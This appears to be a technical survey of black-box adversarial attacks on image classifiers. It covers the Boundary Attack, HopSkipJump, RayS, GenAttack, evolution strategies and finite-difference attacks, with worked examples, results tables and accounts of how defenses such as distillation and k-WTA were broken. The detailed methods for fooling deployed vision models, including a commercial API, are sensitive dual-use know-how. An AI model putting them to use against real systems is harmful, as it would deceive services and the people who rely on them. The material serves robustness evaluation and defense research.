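A two-pixel picture can illustrate one iteration. Suppose the original has the values (50, 50) and the model mislabels any picture whose first value is above 85. The closest adversarial example is then just beyond (85, 50), at a distance of about 35. Suppose the attack has reached (90, 80), which the model mislabels because 90 is above 85. This picture differs from the original by (40, 30), a distance of 50.

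With δ = 0.2, the random step has a length of 10. Suppose it is (6, −8), at right angles to the line back to the original. The difference from the original becomes (46, 22), which has a length of 51.0, and scaling it back to 50 gives (45.1, 21.6). The picture is now (95.1, 71.6). Its label is still wrong, so the attack moves towards the original. With ε = 0.1, the distance falls from 50 to 45 and the picture becomes (90.6, 69.4). The first value is still above 85, so the attack keeps the picture.

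If the random step had been (−6, 8) instead, the sideways move would have ended at (83.3, 87.3). The model labels that picture correctly, so the attack would have stayed at (90, 80) and drawn another step. Over many iterations the picture moves along the boundary towards (85, 50). Every sideways move from there lowers the first value below 85, so the model labels the result correctly and the attack stops making progress.

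### The test on distilled networks

Brendel and colleagues first tested the attack on undefended networks, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. They measured perturbation size as the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values in the image, and took the median over the images. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack found slightly smaller perturbations than all three gradient attacks tested. On MNIST and ImageNet, it ranked second among the four attacks.

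They then trained distilled versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, following Carlini and Wagner's implementation, and gave the attack only the top label. The gradient attack in this comparison was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and looks for the smallest step along it that changes the label. The table gives the median perturbation sizes.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
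|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.042 | fails | 0.000025 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

Brendel and colleagues describe the perturbations for the distilled and standard networks as fairly similar. They conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness and that their attack can break defenses based on gradient masking.

The conclusion is right, though "fairly similar" fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. Taking square roots converts the figures to ordinary distances, and by that measure the distilled network needs a perturbation about 8% larger on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change to a CIFAR-10 value rises from about 0.6 to 0.9 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is still too small to see. The increase may reflect a little real robustness, or the search may have stopped further from the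 closest adversarial example on the distilled network. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation.

FGSM was the weakest of the three gradient attacks on the undefended networks, so its failure alone would be little evidence about the others. An evaluator using the Boundary Attack would have found the adversarial examples without knowing anything about temperatures or saturation. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, first worked out why distillation stopped Papernot's attack and then modified that attack to get past it.

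The attack also worked on Clarifai's commercial online image recognition service, whose internals were hidden. Brendel and colleagues attacked its models for brand names and celebrities using only the name that the service returned. Most of the perturbations were much larger than those on the ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise, but most altered images were nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

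### Why masking does not affect the label

The predicted label depends only on the order of the logits, so a defense can multiply the logits by 100, round the probabilities or hide them without changing the label of any image. Given the same random draws, the Boundary Attack then takes the same steps as it would on the unaltered model.

A score-based attack has no such guarantee. In the distilled network above, the computer stores the true class's probability as exactly 1 both before and after a small change to the image. The difference is 0, so an attack that estimates slopes from these probabilities gets no useful information. Carlini and colleagues warn that defenses that threshold their outputs can stop score-based attacks in this way, and that label-only attacks are harder to block by accident. They recommend trying at least one label-only attack in every evaluation.

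A defense can still interfere with the Boundary Attack by changing which labels the model predicts. Moving the decision boundary further from the original images would make the model more robust. A boundary that is jagged or changes with every query would make the search harder without removing the adversarial examples.

### HopSkipJump: estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

The Boundary Attack uses its rejected steps only to adjust the step sizes, although each rejection also gives information about the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses every answer, including the rejections, to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round of this attack has three stages.

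The attack first uses a binary search to find the boundary between the original image, which the model labels correctly, and an image it labels incorrectly. It tests the midpoint of the two images, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats until it has a mislabeled image just past the boundary.

Second, the attack estimates a direction. It draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and queries the model a small distance δ away from the boundary image x in each direction. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is

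direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

The attack keeps the directions that lead further into the wrong region, reverses the others, and averages them all. In the two-pixel example, let x be on the boundary at (85, 60), and suppose the attack draws the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The first two raise the first value and give a wrong label, so φ = +1. The other two lower it, so φ = −1 and the attack reverses them to (0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). The average of the four is then (0.6, 0), which points straight across the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, if the model's scores vary smoothly at the boundary, the estimate on average lines up with the true gradient of the margin there as δ shrinks.

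Third, the attack jumps in the estimated direction. It first tries a jump whose length is the distance to the original divided by √t, where t is the round number, and halves the length until the label is wrong. The next round begins with another binary search back towards the original.

The binary search never ends exactly on the boundary, which causes two problems. If δ is too small, every probe lands on the wrong-label side and gives the same answer, so the attack uses a δ proportional to the current distance from the original. Even with a good δ, there are usually more +1 answers than −1 answers, which adds noise, so the attack subtracts the average answer from each one before combining them.

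The estimate gives much better results when queries are few. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images that undefended networks classified correctly. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance to the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Queries per image | CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary Attack | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
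|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump also has a version for the ℓ∞ norm, which uses only the sign of its estimated gradient to update each pixel. On a distilled MNIST network, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, it found adversarial examples for 86% of the images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. Distillation barely affected the number of queries the attack needed.

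Chen, Jordan and Wainwright then tried a model that has no gradient. It sets each MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold, and passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. With a threshold of 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. HopSkipJump worked even though the proof about its estimated direction does not apply to this model, whose scores change in jumps.

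### RayS: searching over corners

The Boundary Attack and the main version of HopSkipJump minimise the ℓ2 distance, while most defenses state an ℓ∞ budget. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) introduced a label-only attack for ℓ∞ that estimates no gradient. Earlier work had found that PGD under an ℓ∞ budget usually ends with nearly every value changed by the full budget, up or down. RayS therefore considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. Moving from the original image along such a direction changes every value by the same amount r, and the attack searches for the direction that changes the label at the smallest r.

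RayS begins with every entry of the direction d at +1 and the best radius so far set to infinity. It then flips the signs of a block of entries and queries the model once along the new direction at the best radius so far, which Chen and Gu call a fast check. If the model labels that image correctly, RayS drops the direction. If the label is wrong, the new direction may be better, and RayS finds its radius by binary search. The first block is the whole image, followed by each half, each quarter and so on, because neighbouring pixels tend to need changes of the same sign.

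The fast check saves most of the queries. When the best radius so far is 0.047, finding a new radius to within 0.001 takes about six halvings, and the check replaces them with one query for each direction that doesn't improve on the best. The evaluator has to choose only one setting, the maximum number of queries. But the check assumes that the label changes only once along a direction. If a direction passes through a small pocket of wrong labels and returns to correct ones before the best radius, RayS discards the direction and misses the pocket.

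Chen and Gu proposed RayS as a check for models that are "falsely robust". They ran it on five published CIFAR-10 defenses, using 1,000 test images, up to 40,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale). All five are forms of adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. Two of them are the method of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. The other three were newer, and their papers claimed the highest robust accuracy at the time. Sensible adversarial training (SENSE) stops altering a training image once the model gets it wrong. Feature scattering generates the training perturbations without using labels, and adversarial interpolation alters the training labels as well as the images.

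The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images and under each attack. Both gradient attacks are 100-step PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a margin loss.

| Defense | Unaltered | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| SENSE | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
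| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

On the two older defenses, RayS did slightly worse than PGD, as a label-only attack should if the gradients are reliable. On the three newer ones, accuracy under RayS was 17.6 to 28.4 percentage points lower than under PGD with the cross-entropy loss. All three newer defenses looked more robust than TRADES under that PGD attack, but were less robust than ordinary adversarial training under RayS.

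Score-based attacks were much less effective at revealing the problem. On adversarial interpolation, Square Attack left 69.0% accuracy, almost the same as PGD with the margin loss, while RayS left 46.9%. An evaluator who had run PGD and cross-checked it with a score-based attack would have gotten similar results from both and concluded that the model was about 69% robust.

Chen and Gu suggest that the loss functions are at fault. A model can assign the true class the same probability on two altered images, and so the same cross-entropy, even though one image has a strong rival class and is much closer to being misclassified. The loss therefore doesn't help an attack choose the more promising image, and they argue that similar cases exist for the margin loss. RayS compares distances to actual errors, so a smaller distance is always an improvement. They call this a partial explanation and did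 not test it separately. It fits the results for feature scattering, where changing the loss from cross-entropy to margin accounted for 15.6 points of the drop. It fits adversarial interpolation less well, because the margin loss accounted for only 6.4 points there and RayS for another 22.

On the adversarially trained model, RayS failed but PGD succeeded on at least 3.4% of all test images, so RayS probably also missed some vulnerable images on the newer defenses.

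### Fewer queries

Much of the later work on label-only attacks tries to use fewer queries, mainly because an online service can limit them or notice many similar images. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of these methods. One variant of the Boundary Attack favours random steps that are more likely to succeed, and another, AHA, uses the answers to all past queries to choose the next step. OPT and Sign-OPT search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. They estimate how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, using a binary search to find each distance.

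Wang and colleagues observe that an attack can choose between two directions without measuring the distance to the boundary in either one. Their attack, ADBA, makes two new directions by flipping a different block of signs for each, as RayS does, and tries both at the same radius. If only one changes the label, the boundary is closer in that direction, and the attack keeps it. If both change the label, the attack tries a smaller radius, and if neither does, it tries a larger one. A version that picks the radius from the typical distribution of boundary distances needs four queries on average to separate two directions.

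The method loses some precision because the attack never finds the exact radius of the direction it keeps, and may replace that direction with a slightly worse one. It may still benefit an attacker with a few thousand queries, but an evaluator who can run the model without limit has less reason to accept the loss and should care more about how small a perturbation the attack eventually reaches.

### Queries, starting points and local minima

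The Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge when attacking an ImageNet network, although far fewer were enough to produce a change that people would hardly notice. HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. An evaluator who stops an attack before it converges gets a larger distance than the attack could have reached, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

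More queries do not help if the attack has settled on an adversarial example from which it cannot reach the closest one by short steps. If the model in the two-pixel example also mislabels any picture whose second value is below 30, the closest adversarial example to the original at (50, 50) is just beyond (50, 30), at a distance of 20. An attack that has reached (85, 50) would still report a distance of 35, because every short step from there that doesn't increase the distance from the original leads to a correctly labeled picture.

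When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. HopSkipJump did worse on ImageNet when it had to produce a particular wrong class, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that starting from an arbitrary image of that class may trap it in a bad local minimum. RayS always starts from the same direction, and with enough queries it stops at one that no single sign change can improve, though changing several signs at once might still bring the boundary closer. For the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, an evaluator can reduce the risk of a bad local minimum by running the attack from several starting images and keeping the smallest perturbation for each test image.

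Randomised models pose a different difficulty, since they can label the same image differently on different queries. HopSkipJump became unstable against a defense that takes a majority vote over the labels of many noisy copies of an image, because the attack's binary search could not locate the boundary reliably. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright made the search coarser, and with 10,000 to 50,000 queries the attack then matched a BPDA attack built for that defense. They also point out that every attack of this kind must query the model near its boundary, so a defender could hamper all such attacks by limiting those queries or by answering "unknown" when the model's confidence is low.

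## Evolutionary search: GenAttack against image transformations

The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS each improve one candidate image at a time. An evolutionary attack keeps a group of candidates, scores them all and builds the next group from the better ones. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The attack is score-based because it uses the model's class probabilities, but it never estimates a gradient. They tested it on several defended models, including three that transform each image before classification, leaving PGD without a usable gradient.

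### One generation

GenAttack tries to make the model output a chosen wrong class, t. It starts with a population of six candidates, each a copy of the original image with random noise between −ε and ε added to every value. Each generation then goes as follows:

1. Query the model on every candidate and compute its fitness, the logarithm of the probability of t minus the logarithm of the other classes' total probability.
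2. If the model labels the fittest candidate t, return that image and stop.
3. Otherwise, copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each of the five remaining places, draw two parents at random. A candidate's chance is proportional to e^(fitness/τ), where τ is a temperature, so fitter candidates are more likely to become parents.
5. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
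6. With probability ρ for each value, add a random shift between −αε and αε (mutation).
7. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit.

On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues set ε to 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale, or 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. They started with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, so mutation shifts about half the values by up to 5.1. Suppose a value is 120 in the original, 112 in one parent and 130 in the other. If the child takes 130 and mutation adds 4, step 7 brings the resulting 134 back to 132.75.

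Large mutations help early on but can later stall the search. Whenever the best fitness goes 100 generations without improving, the attack multiplies ρ and α by 0.9, down to minimums of 0.1 and 0.15. At those minimums, mutation shifts a tenth of the values by up to 1.9.

The temperature τ determines how much the attack uses candidates other than the best one. At τ = 1, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the odds of class t. If the six candidates give t probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%, the best one has a 36% chance at each draw. The commands that Alzantot published with the code use τ = 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. This raises the odds to the tenth power, and the best candidate's chance is then above 99%. For nearly every child, both parents are the same image, so crossover has no effect and the attack mostly mutates a single image.

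The published crossover rule also has a flaw. It takes each value from the first parent with a probability equal to that parent's fitness divided by the sum of both fitnesses. Fitness is negative until t has more than half the probability, and when both parents have negative fitness, the rule takes more values from the worse parent. The rule was probably meant to use the selection probabilities from step 4.

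Each candidate takes one query per generation. A larger population succeeds in fewer generations but may use more queries overall. Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six after trying several sizes on 20 images.

### Comparison with ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, which estimates the gradient one value at a time, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The undefended models had classified these images correctly, and each attack had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows success rates and the median number of queries over successful attacks.

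| Model | ε (0 to 1 scale) | GenAttack success | GenAttack queries | ZOO success | ZOO queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 | 6% | 3,584,623 |

The comparison with ZOO somewhat favours GenAttack, because ZOO also tries to make the perturbation small, while GenAttack only has to keep it within a set limit. GenAttack's advantage over better gradient estimators is much smaller. Alzantot and colleagues list 14,737 queries for NES on the undefended ImageNet model, but Ilyas and colleagues had reported a median of 11,550 under the same perturbation limit, only slightly more than GenAttack needed.

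### Tests on defended models

The defense in the last row of the table, introduced in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), trains a network partly on adversarial examples made from other networks. It was effective against transfer attacks, and many leading entries in a 2017 competition built on the released model. GenAttack succeeded on 95% of the images with about twice as many queries as on the undefended model. This result shows that testing only with transfer attacks had overestimated the model's robustness. It is not evidence of gradient masking, since Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack succeeded on every image.

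The three image transformations and the JPEG defense that SPSA broke came from the same work by Chuan Guo and co-authors. The next table gives GenAttack's results.

| Transformation | ε (0 to 1 scale) | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet success | ImageNet queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 89% | 23,822 |
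| Total variation minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 5,888 × 32 | not tested | not tested |

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to a coarser scale. Alzantot and colleagues removed three bits, which would leave 32 of the usual 256 levels, about 8 apart. GenAttack's mutations of up to 5.1 often push a value past a rounding threshold, whereas ZOO's tiny probes almost never do. ZOO succeeded on 8% of the ImageNet images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression.

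SPSA estimates gradients and broke JPEG compression at ε = 2, so Alzantot and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that attacks relying on gradient estimates cannot be applied directly to such transformations. GenAttack's budget for JPEG compression was 0.15, or about 38 on the same scale. The two results are not directly comparable, because GenAttack had the harder task of producing a chosen class, but its success at 38 is little evidence of how robust the defense is at 2 or 8.

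Total variation minimisation drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest by solving a denoising problem. The model's output therefore varies between queries. GenAttack averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries, so the median successful attack took about 188,000 queries. Alzantot and colleagues counted a success only if the model output the chosen class three times in a row. An image that produces the class half the time would pass that test one time in eight, so a few of the successes may be due to luck. The defense also cut accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 80% to 40% when the classifier was not retrained on transformed images.

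### Comparing candidates instead of measuring a slope

SPSA needs the difference between two scores to estimate the slope accurately, whereas GenAttack only needs better candidates to score higher. GenAttack's candidates can also be far enough apart to land on different steps of a staircase-shaped loss.

One-pixel attacks, which may change only a single pixel but by any amount, show the benefit. The attack has to choose which pixel to change, and the loss has little structure to guide that choice. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, compared several methods on this task with 1,000 ImageNet images. One was differential evolution, a population method that forms new candidates from the differences between existing ones. On AlexNet, an older network, NES changed the label on 1.7% of the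 images and differential evolution on 15.4%. On two newer networks, differential evolution succeeded between two and four times as often as NES.

GenAttack can also tolerate some noise when it compares candidates. If one candidate's true fitness is 0.5 higher than another's and the random error is about 0.1, the attack will nearly always rank them correctly. SPSA is more sensitive to such errors because its two probe images are so close together. GenAttack also rescores its best candidate in every generation, so a poor image with one lucky score won't stay in first place for long.

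The method fails if all the candidates have the same score. Roith and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they let an evolutionary search generate perturbations beyond the budget and cut them back to it only before querying the model. Many different perturbations then produced the same image, creating flat regions in the loss. The search needed an average of 984 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 840 when every perturbation stayed within the budget. A distilled network, whose probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, could give all of GenAttack's candidates the same score from the start.

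### High dimensions and smaller search spaces

A comparison provides less information than a measurement, and the difference is greatest when there are many pixel values. A random step in D dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient. If the loss function is locally linear, the best of 50 random steps makes on average about 2.2/√D of the progress of an equally long step along the true gradient. NES would use the same 50 queries as 25 mirrored pairs, combine all the differences, and make about 5/√D of that progress. For the 268,203 values of a large ImageNet photograph, these fractions are about 0.4% and 1%.

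Reducing D helps both methods. GenAttack can evolve a perturbation of 96 by 96 pixels, which has 27,648 values, and enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image. By the estimate above, a tenfold reduction in D makes each step about three times as effective, provided that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. The smaller perturbation and the adaptive mutation settings together reduced the median number of queries on the undefended ImageNet model from 97,493 to 11,081. Alzantot and colleagues made both changes at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

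In the seminar talk *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, Royer (2026) explains why the smaller space has to suit the problem. For methods that test a set of directions and move when one improves the loss, the best guarantee on the number of evaluations grows with D². Choosing the directions at random or searching in random low-dimensional subspaces reduces this to D, but Royer concludes that this is still not enough for adversarial attacks. A low-resolution perturbation does better because it uses a known property of images.

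Royer also tries perturbations that are products of two thin matrices. A 32 by 32 pattern of rank 3 needs 192 numbers instead of 1,024. In early tests on 75 CIFAR-10 images, fixed search directions worked well at low rank, and random ones worked better at higher rank.

### Evolution strategies and covariance adaptation

An evolution strategy draws new candidates from a probability distribution instead of using GenAttack's crossover, then shifts the distribution towards the best candidates. The simplest version, the (1+1) strategy, has one parent and one child. If the child's loss is at least as good as the parent's, the child replaces the parent and the step size doubles. Otherwise, the step size shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4), about 1.19. Four failures cancel one success, so the step size settles where about one child in five replaces its parent.

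Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) also learns the shape of the distribution. If good candidates tend to raise two values together, it starts proposing changes that do the same. This requires a matrix with D² entries, about 72 billion for the large photograph. Diagonal CMA-ES stores only one step size per value, so its memory use grows in proportion to D, but it cannot learn which values should change together.

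Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, made these strategies practical for ImageNet by dividing the image into a 50 by 50 grid of tiles and changing all the pixels in a tile by the same amount, which leaves 7,500 values to search. They wrote each change as ε · tanh(w), which always lies between −ε and ε, so the search could choose any w without exceeding the budget. The table shows their results on the undefended ImageNet model that GenAttack had attacked, at the same ε of 0.05. They allowed 10,000 queries to cause any misclassification and 100,000 to reach a chosen class.

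| Strategy | Any wrong class: success | Median queries | Chosen class: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1), with occasional very large steps | 97.3% | 63 | 83.2% | 6,049 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 191 | 94.0% | 3,797 |
| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 259 | 100% | 4,692 |

The simple strategy is fastest for untargeted attacks, while CMA-ES's learned covariance matrix helps with targeted ones. On the targeted task, CMA-ES used less than half of GenAttack's 11,081 queries, though on different images. Much of the speed on the untargeted task comes from the tiling, since drawing tiled perturbations at random, without learning from the scores, succeeded on 38% of the images.

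A search over a coarse space can also miss adversarial examples. Meunier and colleagues used CMA-ES to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8. It succeeded on 30.4% of the images with 10 by 10 tiles, but on 40.2% with 20 by 20 tiles or when every pixel could vary independently. A failed attack in a small space is therefore weaker evidence of robustness. The finer searches also beat a 20-step PGD attack, which succeeded on 36%, but 20 steps may have been too few for a strong attack.

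### Whether evolutionary methods still compete

*An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020) compared GenAttack with later attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It found that methods setting every pixel to one end of its allowed range generally did better than those that search the whole range, as GenAttack does. The study recommends testing defenses with as many different algorithms as possible.

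Roith and colleagues tested a newer population method, consensus-based optimisation. Its candidates drift towards a weighted average that favours those with the best scores, and each candidate moves more randomly the farther it is from that average. In targeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, the method needed a median of 310 queries, compared with 645 for diagonal CMA-ES and 1,786 for NES. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, it failed on 3.5% of the images, while NES failed on 1.7% and Meunier and colleagues' CMA-ES had failed on none.

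Square Attack, a random search that adds square patches, remained ahead of consensus-based optimisation on ImageNet when any wrong class counted as a success. It failed on 0.3% of the images and used 197 queries on average. Consensus-based optimisation failed on 1.2% with 227 queries, and it achieved this only after Roith and colleagues changed its random movement to add squares too.

The gap is smaller on a defended model with a large query budget. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, with ε = 0.3 and a million queries per image, consensus-based optimisation reduced accuracy to 88.53%. Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%, PGD to 89.62%, and the strongest gradient attack listed to 88.0%.

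Evolutionary search can also serve as the first stage of an attack. *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025) reports that CMA-ES alone started quickly on an ImageNet model but did not reach a satisfactory adversarial example. Running CMA-ES first and then a method that learns an approximate gradient produced a satisfactory example in half the time the second method needed alone.

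An evolutionary search can also evolve the inputs of a generative network, which turns them into images. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) do this in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* and report success rates of up to 35% on handwritten digits and 75% on pictures of objects. An image made this way need not be close to any original, so these rates can't be converted into robust accuracy at a given ε.

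## Discontinuous models: k-Winners-Take-All networks and tree ensembles

JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction put a rounding step in front of an ordinary classifier, but in k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) networks and tree ensembles the classifier itself is discontinuous. The k-WTA activation was designed that way to stop gradient attacks, while decision trees are discontinuous by nature. A finite-difference attack broke the k-WTA networks. ZOO, another finite-difference attack, barely affected boosted trees on three of four datasets, although other gradient-free attacks easily fooled the same models.

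### The k-WTA activation

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers and passes it through an activation function before the next layer. The usual activation, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest numbers in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. Since layers differ in size, the method uses a fixed share of numbers to keep, called the sparsity ratio γ. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 1,000 numbers keeps its 100 largest.

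ReLU never causes a jump, because a number has already shrunk to zero by the time ReLU switches it off, but k-WTA can switch off a large number. Suppose a layer produces three numbers, k is 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2, −3 and 1 and sums the results. If the numbers are (5.01, 5.00, 1), only the first survives and the sum is 10.02. If a tiny change to the image makes them (5.00, 5.01, 1), only the second survives and the sum is −15.03. A smaller γ tends to make the jumps larger, because the numbers that swap places are among the largest in the layer.

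A k-WTA network is a linear function of the image as long as every layer keeps the same set of activations. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but unlike in a k-WTA network, its pieces join at their edges. Xiao and colleagues prove, for a single layer with random weights, that the pieces become finer as the layer becomes wider. In a wide network, even a very small change to the image will usually move it into another piece.

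Xiao and colleagues had no difficulty training the network, although training follows the gradient with respect to the weights and the jumps could have made it impossible. They prove that a wide enough layer keeps separate sets of activations for different training images, so adjusting the weights for one image doesn't disturb the others. In practice the sets overlap somewhat, but the occasional jump in one image's loss has little effect on the total over all the images.

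### The case for invalidating the gradient

Some theoretical work suggests that a highly accurate classifier will always have adversarial examples, so Xiao and colleagues tried to make these examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Athalye and colleagues had already broken many defenses with unusable gradients, but Xiao and colleagues argued that theirs was different. BPDA needs a smooth approximation of the part of the model that has no useful derivative, and they knew of none for a k-WTA network. Even if one existed for the activation, an attacker would have to use it in every layer, and its errors would build up through the network.

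They tested this with four gradient attacks: PGD with 40 steps, PGD with momentum, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. They also ran a transfer attack, using PGD on a separate network of a different design. The table shows the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), with γ = 0.1 for the k-WTA networks.

| Training | Activation | Unaltered | PGD | PGD with momentum | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Transfer |
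|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 27.9% | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 46.8% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 73.4% |

Under the strongest attack in each row, k-WTA raised accuracy from 0% to 13.1% with ordinary training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues found similar gains with two other forms of adversarial training and two other network designs. They also noted that their transfer attacks were weaker than their gradient attacks, whereas Athalye and colleagues had seen stronger transfer attacks as a sign of unusable gradients.

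In the table, the four gradient attacks agree to within about 3 percentage points on the adversarially trained ReLU network, but their results range from 50.7% to 70.4% on the k-WTA network with the same training. Such a wide range should make an evaluator suspect that some of the attacks were failing for reasons other than robustness.

### How the defense broke

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. They objected mainly that the k-WTA evaluation included no score-based or decision-based attack on the defended model. A transfer attack is a poor replacement because two networks with the same design but different initial weights can differ greatly internally, so an attacker often needs a much larger perturbation to fool both. They also pointed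 out that the gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and that DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack minimised the ℓ2 distance when the budget was in ℓ∞.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. To see why, they plotted the margin along a random direction from a test image, over a distance of 0.1% of the pixel range, or about a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. Even over that distance, the margin stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again. The gradient describes only the slope of the plateau that the image is on, so taking more PGD steps doesn't solve the problem.

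They concluded that an attack should estimate the slope over a larger region by querying the model. Their attack is essentially NES with many more samples and a much larger standard deviation. At each step it estimates the slope of the cross-entropy loss from 20,000 Gaussian perturbations, drawn in mirrored pairs with a standard deviation equal to the whole budget of 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues had used 50 samples per step and a standard deviation of 0.001, so the new attack used 400 times as many samples and spread them about 30 times as widely. It ran for 100 steps, which took about two million evaluations per image.

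The paper's formula contains gradient symbols, which would mean averaging the model's own gradients at the perturbed images, but its text describes finite differences. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library secml-torch, also describes finite differences. The library includes a version of the attack, and the tutorial explains that it queries the model and doesn't compute the white-box gradient.

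Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% on the network with ordinary training, and from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. The ReLU network with the same adversarial training had kept 43.6% in the original tests, so k-WTA had apparently removed nearly all the benefit of that training. Xiao and colleagues had made the training examples with eight-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network won't learn to resist stronger attacks if the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples. They saw the same problem in several other defenses that included adversarial training.

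The successful attack optimised the same cross-entropy loss as the failed PGD attack, but with a different method. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying several optimisation methods on one loss, a lesson they draw from five of the thirteen defenses. A loss can measure well how close the model is to a mistake and still be hard to differentiate, in which case a score-based or decision-based attack may optimise it better than PGD. They also warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. Such attacks usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less, and both claims for k-WTA were in that range.

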